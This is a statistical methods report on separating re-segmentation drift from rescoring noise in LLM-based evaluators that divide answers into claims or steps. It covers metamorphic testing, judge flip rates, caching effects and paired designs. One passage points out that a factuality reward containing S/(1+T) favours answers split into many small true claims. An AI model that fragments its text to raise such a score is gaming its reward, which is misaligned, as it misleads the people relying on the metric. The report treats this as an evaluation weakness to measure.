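# Telling re-segmentation drift from sampling noise in evaluator scores

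## What re-segmentation does to a score, and why one comparison cannot show it

Many automatic evaluators of text divide an answer into units (claims, reasoning steps, sentences or chunks), judge each unit and combine the verdicts into a score. The score depends on the content of the answer, but it may also depend on where the boundaries between units fall. If the score changes when someone splits, merges or reorders the units without changing the content, the re-segmentation may have caused the change. The evaluator may also give a different score each time it runs, as evaluators that rely on language models tend to do. Anyone who ranks systems by such scores, or trains a model to raise them, needs to distinguish between these causes.

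In this report, the evaluator is the whole scoring procedure, and the judge is the part of it, usually a language model, that gives the verdicts. A partition is one division of an answer into ordered units. Re-segmentation changes the partition but not the content, and each re-segmented version of an answer is called a variant.

### Divide, judge, combine

Evaluators of factual accuracy are the clearest example of the procedure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce five training methods meant to make language models more factual, and gives the formulas for its scores. A language model first divides a response into T atomic claims, each carrying a single piece of information. The judge then checks each claim against evidence (VeriScore, the evaluator used for long answers, retrieves ten web search results per claim)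 and finds S of them supported. The simplest score is precision, S/T. The paper also reports recall, which is S divided by a fixed target number of claims K and capped at 1, and F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Other evaluators also divide, judge and combine, but they differ in the details. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language-model agent to search the web for each fact. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) describes an evaluator that divides an agent's answer and a reference answer into claims, pairs the claims, and marks each match yes or no, with no partial credit.

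### Drift without any noise

Suppose an answer has six claims, five of them supported, so its precision is 5/6, or 83.3%. One of the supported claims reads: "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911." A finer divider would split this into four claims: her profession, her birthplace and one for each prize. All four are true, so the evaluator would count eight supported claims out of nine, for a precision of 88.9%. The score would rise by 5.6 points even though the answer is the same.

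In general, splitting one supported claim into k supported pieces changes precision from S/T to (S + k − 1)/(T + k − 1), a gain of (k − 1)(T − S) / [T(T + k − 1)]. The gain is zero when every claim in the answer is already supported (S = T). Other changes to the same six claims have different effects, and F1@K responds differently from precision. The table uses K = 20 and gives each piece the verdict of the claim it came from.

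| Partition of the same answer | Supported / total | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/6 | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| One supported claim split into four | 8/9 | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| The unsupported claim split into four | 5/9 | 55.6% | 34.5% |
| Two supported claims merged | 4/5 | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| Claims reordered | 5/6 | 83.3% | 38.5% |

The split that adds 5.6 points to precision adds 16.7 to F1@20, because recall counts supported claims and the split creates three extra ones. Reordering changes neither score. It would matter to an evaluator of reasoning that gives credit only for the steps before the first mistake, because moving the mistaken step earlier removes credit for the steps that now follow it.

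The third row is the least realistic. An unsupported claim often contains one wrong detail among several right ones, so if a divider splits it into four pieces, the judge will probably pass three of them. The result is again 8/9, but here the judge saw different units and gave different verdicts, whereas in the Curie case only the counting changed.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, makes the same point about fact-checking pipelines in general, and *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore, an early evaluator of this type, is sensitive to how the text is divided. That paper also treats the score from the best available division as the most reliable estimate of the text's true precision. On this view, 88.9% may well be a better number than 83.3%, since the finer division gives the Curie sentence credit for everything in it. A change of score under re-segmentation therefore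 shows that the score depends on a choice its readers usually don't know about, not that the new score is wrong.

If the verdicts are fixed, you don't need statistics: you can run the evaluator once on each partition and subtract one score from the other. Any difference comes from the boundaries, because nothing else changed.

### When the evaluator runs again

If the divider or the judge is stochastic, subtracting one score of the original from one score of the variant is not enough to measure drift. A repeat is another scoring of the same, unchanged version, and the variation among repeats is the rescoring noise. Drift is the variant's expected score minus the original's expected score, which averages out that noise.

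Rescoring noise can enter at the dividing stage, before the judge sees any claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. The list for one biography contained both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader", and the evaluator counted each as a supported claim. A stochastic divider like this can segment the same answer differently on each run, but *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* assumes that the divider recovers the same atomic claims even when the response's format changes. Judges add variation too, and language-model judges do so even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness.

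Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts with SAFE, and the two averages differed by 1.51 points, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to +5.04. They had earlier measured a gain of 2.72 points for one of the training methods over its base model. That gain lay inside the interval, so rescoring alone could have produced it. A drift of two or three points would be just as hard to tell from noise.

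Fixing the random seed does not reliably solve the problem with neural networks. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2025) gives several reasons, including that parallel computation on graphics processors can vary even with a fixed seed. Re-segmentation adds another difficulty. *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues, 2007) notes that comparison under a fixed seed works only for exactly the same program, and fails for an equivalent one that draws its random numbers in a different order. A variant with nine units needs nine verdicts where the original needed six. If the judge draws its random numbers from one stream, every unit after the split gets different numbers, so the seed no longer holds the noise constant between the two versions.

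### Testing without a right answer

If the correct score were known, one could check each version against it, but most long answers have no such score. Software testers face the same problem with programs whose correct output nobody can work out independently, and they call it the oracle problem. One way to address it is metamorphic testing, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces to a 1998 technical report by Chen and colleagues. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks the relation between the two results rather than whether a single output is correct.

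The survey's standard example is a program that computes the sine function. A tester may not know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but she knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program should return the same number for π − 12. If it does not, it has a fault. Here x is the source test case and π − x is the follow-up. For an evaluator, the original answer is the source, the variant is the follow-up, and the relation is that equal content should get equal scores.

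The relation is only as reliable as the claim that the content is equal. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports roughly 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations, with an average failure rate of 18%. It warns that some failures are false positives, because a transformation can accidentally change a text's meaning. Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning, for instance when a qualifier such as "according to her brother" stays with one piece and is missing from the others.

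In the sine example, the check is a test of equality (up to rounding). This doesn't work when the output is random, because two runs of the same source case already differ. In 2007, Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing, which runs the source and the follow-up several times each and replaces the equality check with a hypothesis test on the two sets of outputs. Yoo's *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* gives a short algorithm that derives the follow-up from the source, runs the program N times on each, and tests the hypothesis that the two samples have the same mean. The program fails if the test rejects that hypothesis and passes otherwise.

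Yoo's own application is a case of reordering. His program used simulated annealing, a randomised search method, to choose features for the next release of a software product under a fixed budget. The order of the candidate features in the input should not affect the quality of the selection, so he shuffled them and compared the scores of the solutions with a rank test. The result of such a test is never certain. Yoo takes a rejected hypothesis as a sign that the program is more likely to be faulty, and one that survives as a sign that it probably is not.

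That second inference needs care, because a test can also fail to reject a hypothesis when there are too few runs. For an evaluator, the null hypothesis is that the mean drift over answers is zero, and a test of it can go wrong in two ways. A type I error occurs when the test rejects the hypothesis although only rescoring noise separates the two sets of scores, so noise is attributed to the boundaries. A type II error occurs when the boundaries do move the score but the test fails to reject the hypothesis, so real drift is dismissed as noise.

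Guderlei and colleagues considered it far worse to pass a faulty program than to reject a correct one, and they criticised an earlier method for limiting only the risk of rejecting a correct program. Two other studies had swapped the hypotheses, treating a program as faulty until the data showed otherwise, but they did not limit the risk of rejecting a correct one.

Whether the same ranking of errors holds for an evaluator depends on what people use it for. Wrongly blaming the boundaries wastes some work on a sound metric. Missing real drift could do more harm, particularly if the score serves as a training reward. One of the rewards that Amatya and colleagues examined contains the term S/(1 + T). This term gives 0.71 for five supported claims out of six and 0.77 for ten out of twelve, although the precision is the same. For the eight out of nine in the Curie example, it gives 0.80. Training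 a model on this reward therefore favors text that divides into many small true claims.

### A model of the score and a running example

The argument so far fits into one line:

observed score = expected score of the original + drift + rescoring noise

The drift term is zero for the original. Subtracting the original's score from the variant's therefore removes the original's expected score, which both scores include, and leaves the drift plus the difference between two draws of noise. Under the model's assumptions, the noise averages to zero over many repeats, and the repeats are independent draws. The tests of Guderlei and colleagues similarly require software that carries no state from one run to the next. An evaluator that reuses stored verdicts would violate this requirement.

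In a hypothetical example, an evaluator scores 100 answers from 0 to 100, and each answer has one variant.

| Quantity | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation (SD) of expected scores between answers | 15 |
| SD of rescoring noise, for original and variant alike | 6 |
| SD of drift across answers | 4 |
| Observed mean drift, variant minus original | −1.5 |
| Tolerance | 2 |

The tolerance is the largest drift, in either direction, that would not matter for the decision based on the score, and it must be set before the test. A metric is partition-sensitive if its drift over a stated set of re-segmentations exceeds the tolerance.

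When an evaluator scores each version of a single answer from the hundred once, both scores carry noise with an SD of 6, so their difference carries noise with an SD of √(6² + 6²), about 8.5 points. If the noise is roughly normal and the drift is zero, the two scores will still differ by at least 5.6 points, the size of the change in the Curie example, about half the time, and by more than 10 points nearly a quarter of the time. If the drift for this answer is −1.5, the variant will still score higher about 43% of the time.

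A formal test on that one pair does not help much. At the usual 5% level, it would reject zero drift only if the scores differed by at least 16.6 points, so it would detect a true drift of 5.6 points only about one time in ten.

Scoring the same answer more times would reduce the noise, but it would only give a better estimate of that answer's drift. Drift varies between answers, with an SD of 4 here. Even if the true mean is −1.5, about 35 of the 100 answers would drift upwards (again assuming a normal distribution), and anyone who picked one of those would conclude that re-segmentation raises scores. The mean over all 100 answers varies much less than any single difference, but it is still an estimate. The observed mean of −1.5 is within the tolerance of 2, but until its margin of error is calculated, the true mean drift could be zero or beyond −2.

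## Measuring how much an evaluator disagrees with itself

The running example assumes that rescoring noise has an SD of 6 points. For a real evaluator, you have to estimate the SD by rescoring unchanged answers and measuring how much each answer's scores vary.

### Which stages to run again

A repeat run can start from the raw answer, which reruns both the divider and the judge, or from a stored partition, which reruns only the judge. Combining the verdicts is normally plain arithmetic and adds no noise. If the evaluator looks up evidence, that stage can also vary, because a web search may return different pages the next day.

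Which steps to repeat depends on the comparison that follows. Suppose a tester writes out both partitions of the Curie answer by hand, one with six claims and one with nine, and gives each list to the judge. The divider doesn't affect either score, so the repeats should run only the judge. If she instead changes the divider's instructions to ask for finer claims, every run produces a new list, and the repeats must include the divider. Judge-only repeats would then understate the noise, and she could mistake ordinary variation in the divider for drift. Rerunning the divider when the comparison is between two fixed lists overstates the noise and can hide real drift.

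Doing both kinds of repeat shows how much each stage contributes, because the variances add if the stored partitions are typical of what the divider produces. If judge-only repeats in the running example had an SD of 5 and full repeats had the assumed SD of 6, the divider would contribute an SD of √(36 − 25), or about 3.3 points, caused by differences in where it places the boundaries.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found instability similar to that of VeriScore's divider in a related task, in which a language model reads a prompt and lists its structural parts, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar sent each request several times with caching switched off. In one campaign, eleven models each listed the parts of 19 real prompt files, up to three times per file. The parts were not marked in the files. Two runs of the same model on the same file listed the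 same number of parts in only 100 of 508 pairs (20%).

The lists agreed better in another campaign, which used synthetic prompts with most of the parts already marked. Even there, an average of 49% of the disagreements concerned the number or mix of parts and 19% concerned only their labels, so renaming the parts consistently would not have resolved most of the disagreements. Sarkar did not compute an evaluation score from the lists, so the result shows that a dividing stage can be unstable, but not how much this would change a score.

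### Three ways to express the noise

For numerical scores, the basic measure is the within-item SD. Take the repeats of one answer (counting the first scoring as a repeat), find how far each lies from that answer's own mean, and pool the squared distances over all answers:

s² = Σᵢ Σᵣ (xᵢᵣ − x̄ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (Rᵢ − 1)

Here xᵢᵣ is the r-th score of answer i, x̄ᵢ is the mean of that answer's scores, and Rᵢ is its number of repeats. The denominator is the degrees of freedom, to which each answer contributes Rᵢ − 1 because its mean is calculated from the same scores. An answer scored twice adds half the squared difference between its scores to the sum. For example, scores of 71 and 79 add 8²/2 = 32, which on its own would give an estimated SD of 5.7.

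Two mistakes are easy to make here. Taking the SD of all the scores together mixes the noise with the differences between answers, and would give about 16 instead of 6 in the running example. Averaging the answers' SDs instead of their variances gives too low a figure when there are few repeats. With two repeats and normally distributed noise, it is 20% too low, so a true SD of 6 would come out at about 4.8.

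If the evaluator ends in a verdict, such as pass or fail, the flip rate is more useful. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines it as the share of pairs of runs on the same item that disagree, averaged over items. An item that passes in eight of ten runs has 8 × 2 = 16 disagreeing pairs out of 45, a flip rate of 36%. If the evaluator passes an item with probability p, the expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%.

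Other papers use "flip rate" for different quantities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of trials that fall outside the majority verdict, which is 20% for the same item, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

The third measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between items:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + noise variance)

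In the running example, the ICC is 225/(225 + 36), or 0.86. This high value depends on the items as much as on the evaluator. If the SD between the hundred answers were 5 instead of 15, the ICC would fall to 0.41 even though the noise was the same. The ICC measures how well a single score separates good answers from bad ones. Drift is measured in points, so the noise it is compared with should be in points too.

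### Verdicts that change at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its temperature controls how randomly it picks the next. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. Ayyagari tested how far this holds for judges by running four models at temperature zero on a single cloud platform.

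The inputs came mainly from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard with 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 with 805. For each prompt, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer and picks a winner or declares a tie. Ayyagari generated answers from ten models once, which gave 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons, and then ran each judge ten times on those same answers. The table shows the share of run pairs that disagreed.

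| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not complete |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The noisiest judge flipped about 40 times as often as the steadiest, so a noise figure for one judge is of little use for another.

The flips are concentrated in a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of run pairs disagreed, and multiplying these two shares gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.94%. For every judge, between 34% and 40% of run pairs disagreed on the items with inconsistent verdicts, so the judges differed mainly in how many such items they had. Ayyagari interprets these items as mostly close calls, though an ambiguous prompt could have the same effect.

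Totals varied much less between runs than single verdicts did. With each of the four judges, no model switched between beating the reference answers overall and losing to them.

For the cause of the flips, Ayyagari points to three mechanisms from earlier work, without testing them:

- Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. A provider that processes requests in batches of varying size may change that order.
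- Some large models send each token to only a few of their internal sub-networks (a mixture-of-experts design), and the choice can depend on which other customers' requests share the batch.
- The provider may send the same request to different hardware each time.

The customer can't see any of this. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict then continues from a different text.

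Lowering the temperature still reduces disagreement. When Yagubyan reduced it from 1.0 to zero, the average share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still split evenly on one question. Some of the changes in the main experiment may not be noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the first. Swapping the answers changes the input, so rescoring noise should be measured with the order fixed.

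Results for essay scoring are similar. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared repeated scores from eleven judges at temperature 0.7 and at zero, and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variance across repeats to the higher temperature. One judge became fully deterministic at zero, while others kept more than half of their noise. The judges' average scores changed by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Temperature therefore affected the noise far more than the average scores, so noise measured at one temperature is no guide to an evaluator's noise at another.

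### Caches and short windows

Some repeats are not new runs. A provider may cache its responses and return the stored one when it receives the same request again. The evaluator's software may do the same with verdicts. The scores then agree perfectly, and the noise appears to be zero.

Partial caching is harder to notice than full caching. Ayyagari did not disable the provider's cache. Full caching would have made all ten runs identical, and even Haiku's runs differed, but occasional cached responses could have lowered the measured flip rates, so Ayyagari treats them as lower bounds. If Haiku's responses came from the cache more often than the other judges' did, caching would also explain part of the 40-fold gap. The best remedy is to turn caching off in the provider's settings, if they allow it. Adding a different meaningless string to each request also works, but it changes the input slightly,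 so the measured flip rate will include some sensitivity to prompt wording.

Repeats run in one afternoon can also understate the noise because they share the same model version and probably much of the same hardware and load, whereas scores from different weeks may not. The closest evidence comes from version changes, which are larger than day-to-day variation. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. A provider also withdrew one of the twelve judges partway through that study. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main ranking disappeared within ten weeks of the measurements.

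If someone scores the originals before such an update and the variants after it, the shift will look exactly like drift. To guard against this, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same twelve essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. It also makes sense to spread the repeats over the whole period the evaluator will be in use, so that the noise estimate includes day-to-day variation.

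### Numerical scores, and an audit that found little noise

In Yagubyan's main experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini also gave numerical scores from 1 to 10, at temperature 1.0. Each judge scored two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per response. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With both judges pooled, 44.7% of the variance lay within questions, which corresponds to an SD of 0.60 points, or 6 on a 100-point scale. This share is a little higher than the 23% to 42% that the ICCs imply, possibly because pooling the judges and responses added some of their systematic differences to the noise.

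*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, reports slightly lower figures. GPT-4o Mini, run at temperature zero with a fixed seed, scored a sample of 200 instances per task ten times each on every metric that relied on a judge. The average within-item SD ranged from 0.043 to 0.054 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the metric, or roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100.

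The mean over all 200 instances varied much less. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.009 wide for factual correctness, the steadiest metric, and 0.021 for noise sensitivity, the least steady. These widths are small compared with the differences between the best and worst models, but similar to the typical gaps between models ranked next to each other. When three different models judged the same outputs, the SD between judges was two to four times the SD across repeated runs of one judge.

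Sunkavalli concluded that noise was less of a problem, writing that "replication was never the bottleneck". Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Repetition accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in the Portuguese scores.

This seems hard to square with Yagubyan's 44.7%, but most of the contrast disappears when the variances become SDs on a common scale.

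| | Noise SD (out of 100) | SD between items | Share between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan, 29 questions | 6.0 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Sunkavalli, 977 essays | 4.3 | 12.1 | 89% |
| Running example | 6 | 15 | 86% |

The last column leaves out differences between judges. The noise SDs are fairly close, and the higher temperature in Yagubyan's experiment may account for part of the gap. The range of item quality differs much more between the two studies. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little variance between items to compare with the noise, while Sunkavalli's essays ranged from weak to strong.

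Sunkavalli's total also includes the differences between twelve judges, which make the share due to repetition look even smaller. Some judges were consistently harsher than others, which accounted for 16.7% of the variance, and disagreements over particular essays added another 14.3%. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. More repeats would make each judge's score more precise, but they would not bring the judges' scores closer together or closer to the human scores, which is what Sunkavalli means by a bottleneck.

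The audit also measured how reproducible each judge's scores were, with a formula that amounts to the ICC for an average of k repeats:

φ(k) = between-essay variance / (between-essay variance + noise variance / k)

Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one scoring, and the other three needed two scorings. By the same formula, a judge with an ICC of 0.58 for one scoring would need three scorings to reach 0.80.

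Noise that is small compared with the differences between essays can still be too large for detecting drift. In the essay audit, the noise in a single score has an SD of 43 points out of 1,000, compared with the 121 points between essays. But a drift of 20 points, equivalent to the tolerance of 2 in the running example, is less than half that SD. Scoring each essay once or twice is enough to rank them, but checking whether re-segmentation moved one particular essay by 20 points takes many more repeats. Over all 977 essays, the noise would again matter little, because it falls to about 1.4 points in the mean of a single run.

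### How many repeats are enough

Any estimate of the noise has some error. If the noise is roughly normal and equally strong on every answer, the relative error of its estimated SD is about 1/√(2 × degrees of freedom).

| Design | Scorings | Degrees of freedom | Relative error of the SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 repeats of one answer | 5 | 4 | 35% |
| 20 repeats of one answer | 20 | 19 | 16% |
| 2 repeats of each of 10 answers | 20 | 10 | 22% |
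| 2 repeats of each of 100 answers | 200 | 100 | 7% |
| 10 repeats of each of 20 answers | 200 | 180 | 5% |

With a true SD of 6, five repeats of one answer could easily give an estimate anywhere from 2 to 10. Two repeats of each of the hundred answers would nearly always give an estimate between 5.2 and 6.8. That is good enough for most purposes, though any limit later calculated from the SD will be affected by the error in it. The variants need repeats as well, since their noise may differ from the originals'.

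It is better to spread the repeats over many answers, including some close calls in their natural proportion. For the same 200 scorings, the table seems to favour fewer answers with more repeats, but this holds only if the noise is equally strong for every answer, and Ayyagari's results suggest that it usually isn't. Suppose that one answer in eight carries all the noise, roughly as with Gemini's verdicts on Arena-Hard. Scoring 100 answers twice each then gives an error of about 24%, rather than 7%. A sample of 20 answers has a 7% chance of containing no noisy answers, in which case even ten repeats of each would show no noise. With 1,000 scorings, scoring 500 answers twice each would give an error of about 11%, against 15% for scoring 100 answers ten times each.

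Flip rates need even more items, because each pair of verdicts gives little information. If the true flip rate is 5%, scoring 100 items twice gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With a judge as steady as Haiku, the same test would show no flips about 88% of the time.

Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times, but warns that five runs give little information about any single item. If an answer loses all five comparisons, its true chance of winning could still be as high as about 45%.

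Settling the verdict on each item takes more repeats than estimating the average noise, so an evaluator's noise SD can be well known while many of its individual verdicts remain uncertain. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 trials of each question and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched in 86.6% of cases, three in about 90%, and eleven in 95%. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 trials did not reach 95%.

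Another approach is to keep running the evaluator until the average score stabilizes. Sarkar tried this and later found two mistakes in the analysis. The criterion was the smallest number of runs after which the running mean stayed within a tolerance of the long-run mean. But the long-run mean was the mean of all the runs, and there were only two to five of them. After the last run, the criterion compared the mean with itself, so it was always met. Of the 98 combinations of model and prompt, 48 met it only in this way.

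The second mistake was in the tolerance. The documentation described it as relative to the long-run mean, but the code applied an absolute tolerance of 0.05 parts to lists that averaged between 5 and 18 parts. With the absolute tolerance, 50 of the 98 combinations settled before the last run, compared with 80 under a relative tolerance of 5%. Sarkar concluded that the design could not support any fixed number of reruns.

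Choosing the relative error first, then calculating the degrees of freedom it requires, avoids this circularity. For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives 50 degrees of freedom, which takes two scores for each of 50 answers. More answers are needed if a first batch shows that most of the noise comes from a few of them.

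## Pairing each output with its re-segmented version

In the running example, the expected scores of different answers have an SD of 15 points, while repeated scores of the same answer have an SD of 6. If a tester scored 100 answers with their original partitions and 100 other answers with new partitions, the difference between the two averages would depend mostly on which answers were in each group. Scoring the same answers both ways removes this source of variation.

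### The design and its standard error

The paired design has four steps:

1. Score the original version of each answer, once or several times, and average the repeats.
2. Do the same for its variant.
3. Subtract the original's average from the variant's.
4. Average these differences over all the answers.

The result is an estimate of the mean drift. To find its precision, write the original's average score for answer i as μᵢ + ēᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected score and ēᵢ the noise left after averaging. The variant's average is μᵢ + dᵢ + f̄ᵢ, where dᵢ is the drift and f̄ᵢ the variant's own noise. The difference is

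Dᵢ = dᵢ + f̄ᵢ − ēᵢ

The expected score μᵢ cancels, and the spread between good and bad answers goes with it. What remains is the drift, whose SD across answers is τ, and two noise terms, whose variances shrink in proportion to the number of repeats. If these are independent, their variances add, and averaging over n answers divides the total by n:

Var(mean drift) = (τ² + σ_O²/R_O + σ_V²/R_V) / n

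σ_O and σ_V are the noise SDs of the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are the number of times each was scored, including the first. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

Miller (2024) derives the same formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for two language models that answer the same questions. There, τ² is the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores, which equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Pairing therefore helps more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated across items. In Miller's example, pairing cuts the variance by a third when the correlation between the two models is 0.5. Scores for two versions of one answer should correlate much more strongly than scores for two models. In the running example, the versions' single scores correlate at about 0.84, and pairing cuts the variance by five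 sixths.

| Design | Scorings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 100 answers in each group, one run | 200 | 2.32 |
| Paired, 100 answers, one run of each version | 200 | 0.94 |
| Paired, 100 answers, four runs of each version | 800 | 0.58 |
| Paired, 100 answers, ten runs of each version | 2,000 | 0.48 |
| Paired, 400 answers, one run of each version | 800 | 0.47 |

In the unpaired design, each original has a variance of 15² + 6² = 261, and each variant has 15² + 4² + 6² = 277 if drift is unrelated to quality. With 100 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference in means is √(261/100 + 277/100) = 2.32, which is larger in magnitude than the observed drift of −1.5. Scoring each answer repeatedly would hardly help, because even unlimited repeats would only reduce the standard error to 2.16. The unpaired design would need about 610 answers in each group to match the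 standard error of 0.94 that pairing achieves with 100.

The tester can also lose the benefit of paired data by analyzing it as if it were unpaired. If she scores the same 100 answers both ways but calculates a separate standard error for each average and combines the two, she will report a standard error of 2.3 for the difference when the correct value is 0.94.

### When one run of each version is enough

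The formula is mainly useful for planning. To analyse a finished study, you need only the differences. With one run of each version, their SD in the running example is √(16 + 36 + 36), or about 9.4 points, and dividing by √100 gives 0.94 again. The 9.4 already includes both drift and noise, so you don't need to separate them, and adding an allowance for rescoring noise would count that noise twice.

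A paired test of the mean drift is therefore valid without repeats, provided that the noise averages to zero and is independent between answers, and that there are enough answers for the mean difference to be roughly normal. The test remains valid even if the noise is somewhat dependent between the two versions of an answer. In the Curie example, an evaluator that stores its verdicts would reuse them for the five claims that the split didn't change. The noise in those verdicts would cancel in the subtraction, so the formula would overstate the standard error. The standard error estimated from the observed differences would still be right, because those differences would vary less.

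Repeats can make the analysis worse if the tester treats them as extra answers. If she pairs four runs of each version, she gets 400 differences with an SD of 9.4 and might calculate a standard error of 0.47. The correct figure is 0.58, because the four differences for one answer share the same drift. Miller warns against pooling repeats like this. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, avoids the problem by averaging each item's repeats before aggregating over items.

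Some claims, such as those about a single answer, do require repeated runs. With R runs of each version, the standard error of one answer's drift is √(72/R), which is 4.2 points for four runs. Estimating that drift to within 2 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 70 runs of each version, or 14,000 scorings for all 100 answers.

Judging every answer the same number of times is wasteful if a few answers carry most of the noise, as the verdicts in Ayyagari's study suggest. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of judgments among items with different, unknown variances, giving more to the noisier items to reduce the largest error. A tester who does this should choose items by the spread of their scores. If she reruns only the answers whose scores rose surprisingly, she will correct the lucky rises but leave the unlucky falls, which biases the mean drift downwards.

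Repeats are also necessary when drifts cancel. Suppose that re-segmentation raises half the answers' scores by 4 points and lowers the other half by 4. The mean drift is zero, so a test of the mean won't usually detect it, although every answer's score depends on its partition. The drift shows up only in the spread of the differences, which have an SD of 9.4 instead of the 8.5 that noise alone would produce. You need repeats to estimate the noise and see that 9.4 is larger than expected. Even then, an SD estimated from 100 differences has a relative error of about 7%, so this excess could be chance.

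### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two components for language models that answer benchmark questions. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have given a different average. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Averaging over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark reduces prediction noise, but it neither reduces data noise nor reveals it.

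For re-segmentation, rescoring noise takes the place of prediction noise. The paired data noise is the variation in drift between answers.

Wang illustrates the effect of pairing and averaging, using two models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

| Comparison of two models | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
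| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately, because each leaves the variation that the other reduces. Together they reduce the standard error by a factor of three to six. In the running example, however, quality varies so much between the answers that averaging barely helps without pairing. Pairing alone reduces the standard error from 2.32 to 0.94, and adding averaging could reduce it to 0.40.

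Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the data noise between two training runs from the same starting point was about a sixth of the prediction noise. In the running example, noise similarly accounts for 72 of the 88 units of variance. But Wang's data are all scores for correct answers, so the finding may not apply to evaluators that divide text into units.

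Wang also offers a shortcut: using the standard error of one model's score as the standard error of the paired difference. In the running example, this would give 1.6 instead of 0.94. The shortcut fits two different models better than two partitions of the same answer, because the partitions have far more in common.

### New answers or more repeats

Suppose the budget allows B scorings, split equally between originals and variants. With R runs of each version, there is room for B/(2R) answers. If both versions have the same noise SD, σ, substituting this into the formula gives

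Var(mean drift) = 2(Rτ² + 2σ²) / B

The noise term depends only on the total number of scorings. For a fixed total, the drift term grows with every repeat, because more repeats mean fewer answers. One run of each version is therefore always best if getting new answers takes no extra effort. With 800 scorings in the running example, the standard error is 0.58 for 100 answers with four runs of each version, 0.51 for 200 answers with two runs, and 0.47 for 400 answers with one. Using 100 answers with ten runs of each version takes 2,000 scorings and still gives a slightly larger standard error than 400 answers with one run.

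Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same preference in an experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark scored against an answer key. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on a pilot study. Because the pilot had attributed about 80% of the variance to the questions, that design used its calls on new questions until none were left, then varied the prompt wording. A third design ran each question once, and its error stopped falling when the questions ran out.

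Adding a new answer can take more work than scoring it, because someone has to write each variant and check that its content matches the original. If preparing a pair takes as much work as c scorings, the best number of runs of each version is about (σ/τ)√c. In the running example this is 1.5√c, or about five runs when preparation takes as much work as ten scorings. When no new answers are left, the remaining calls can go to repeats or to further variants of the same answers.

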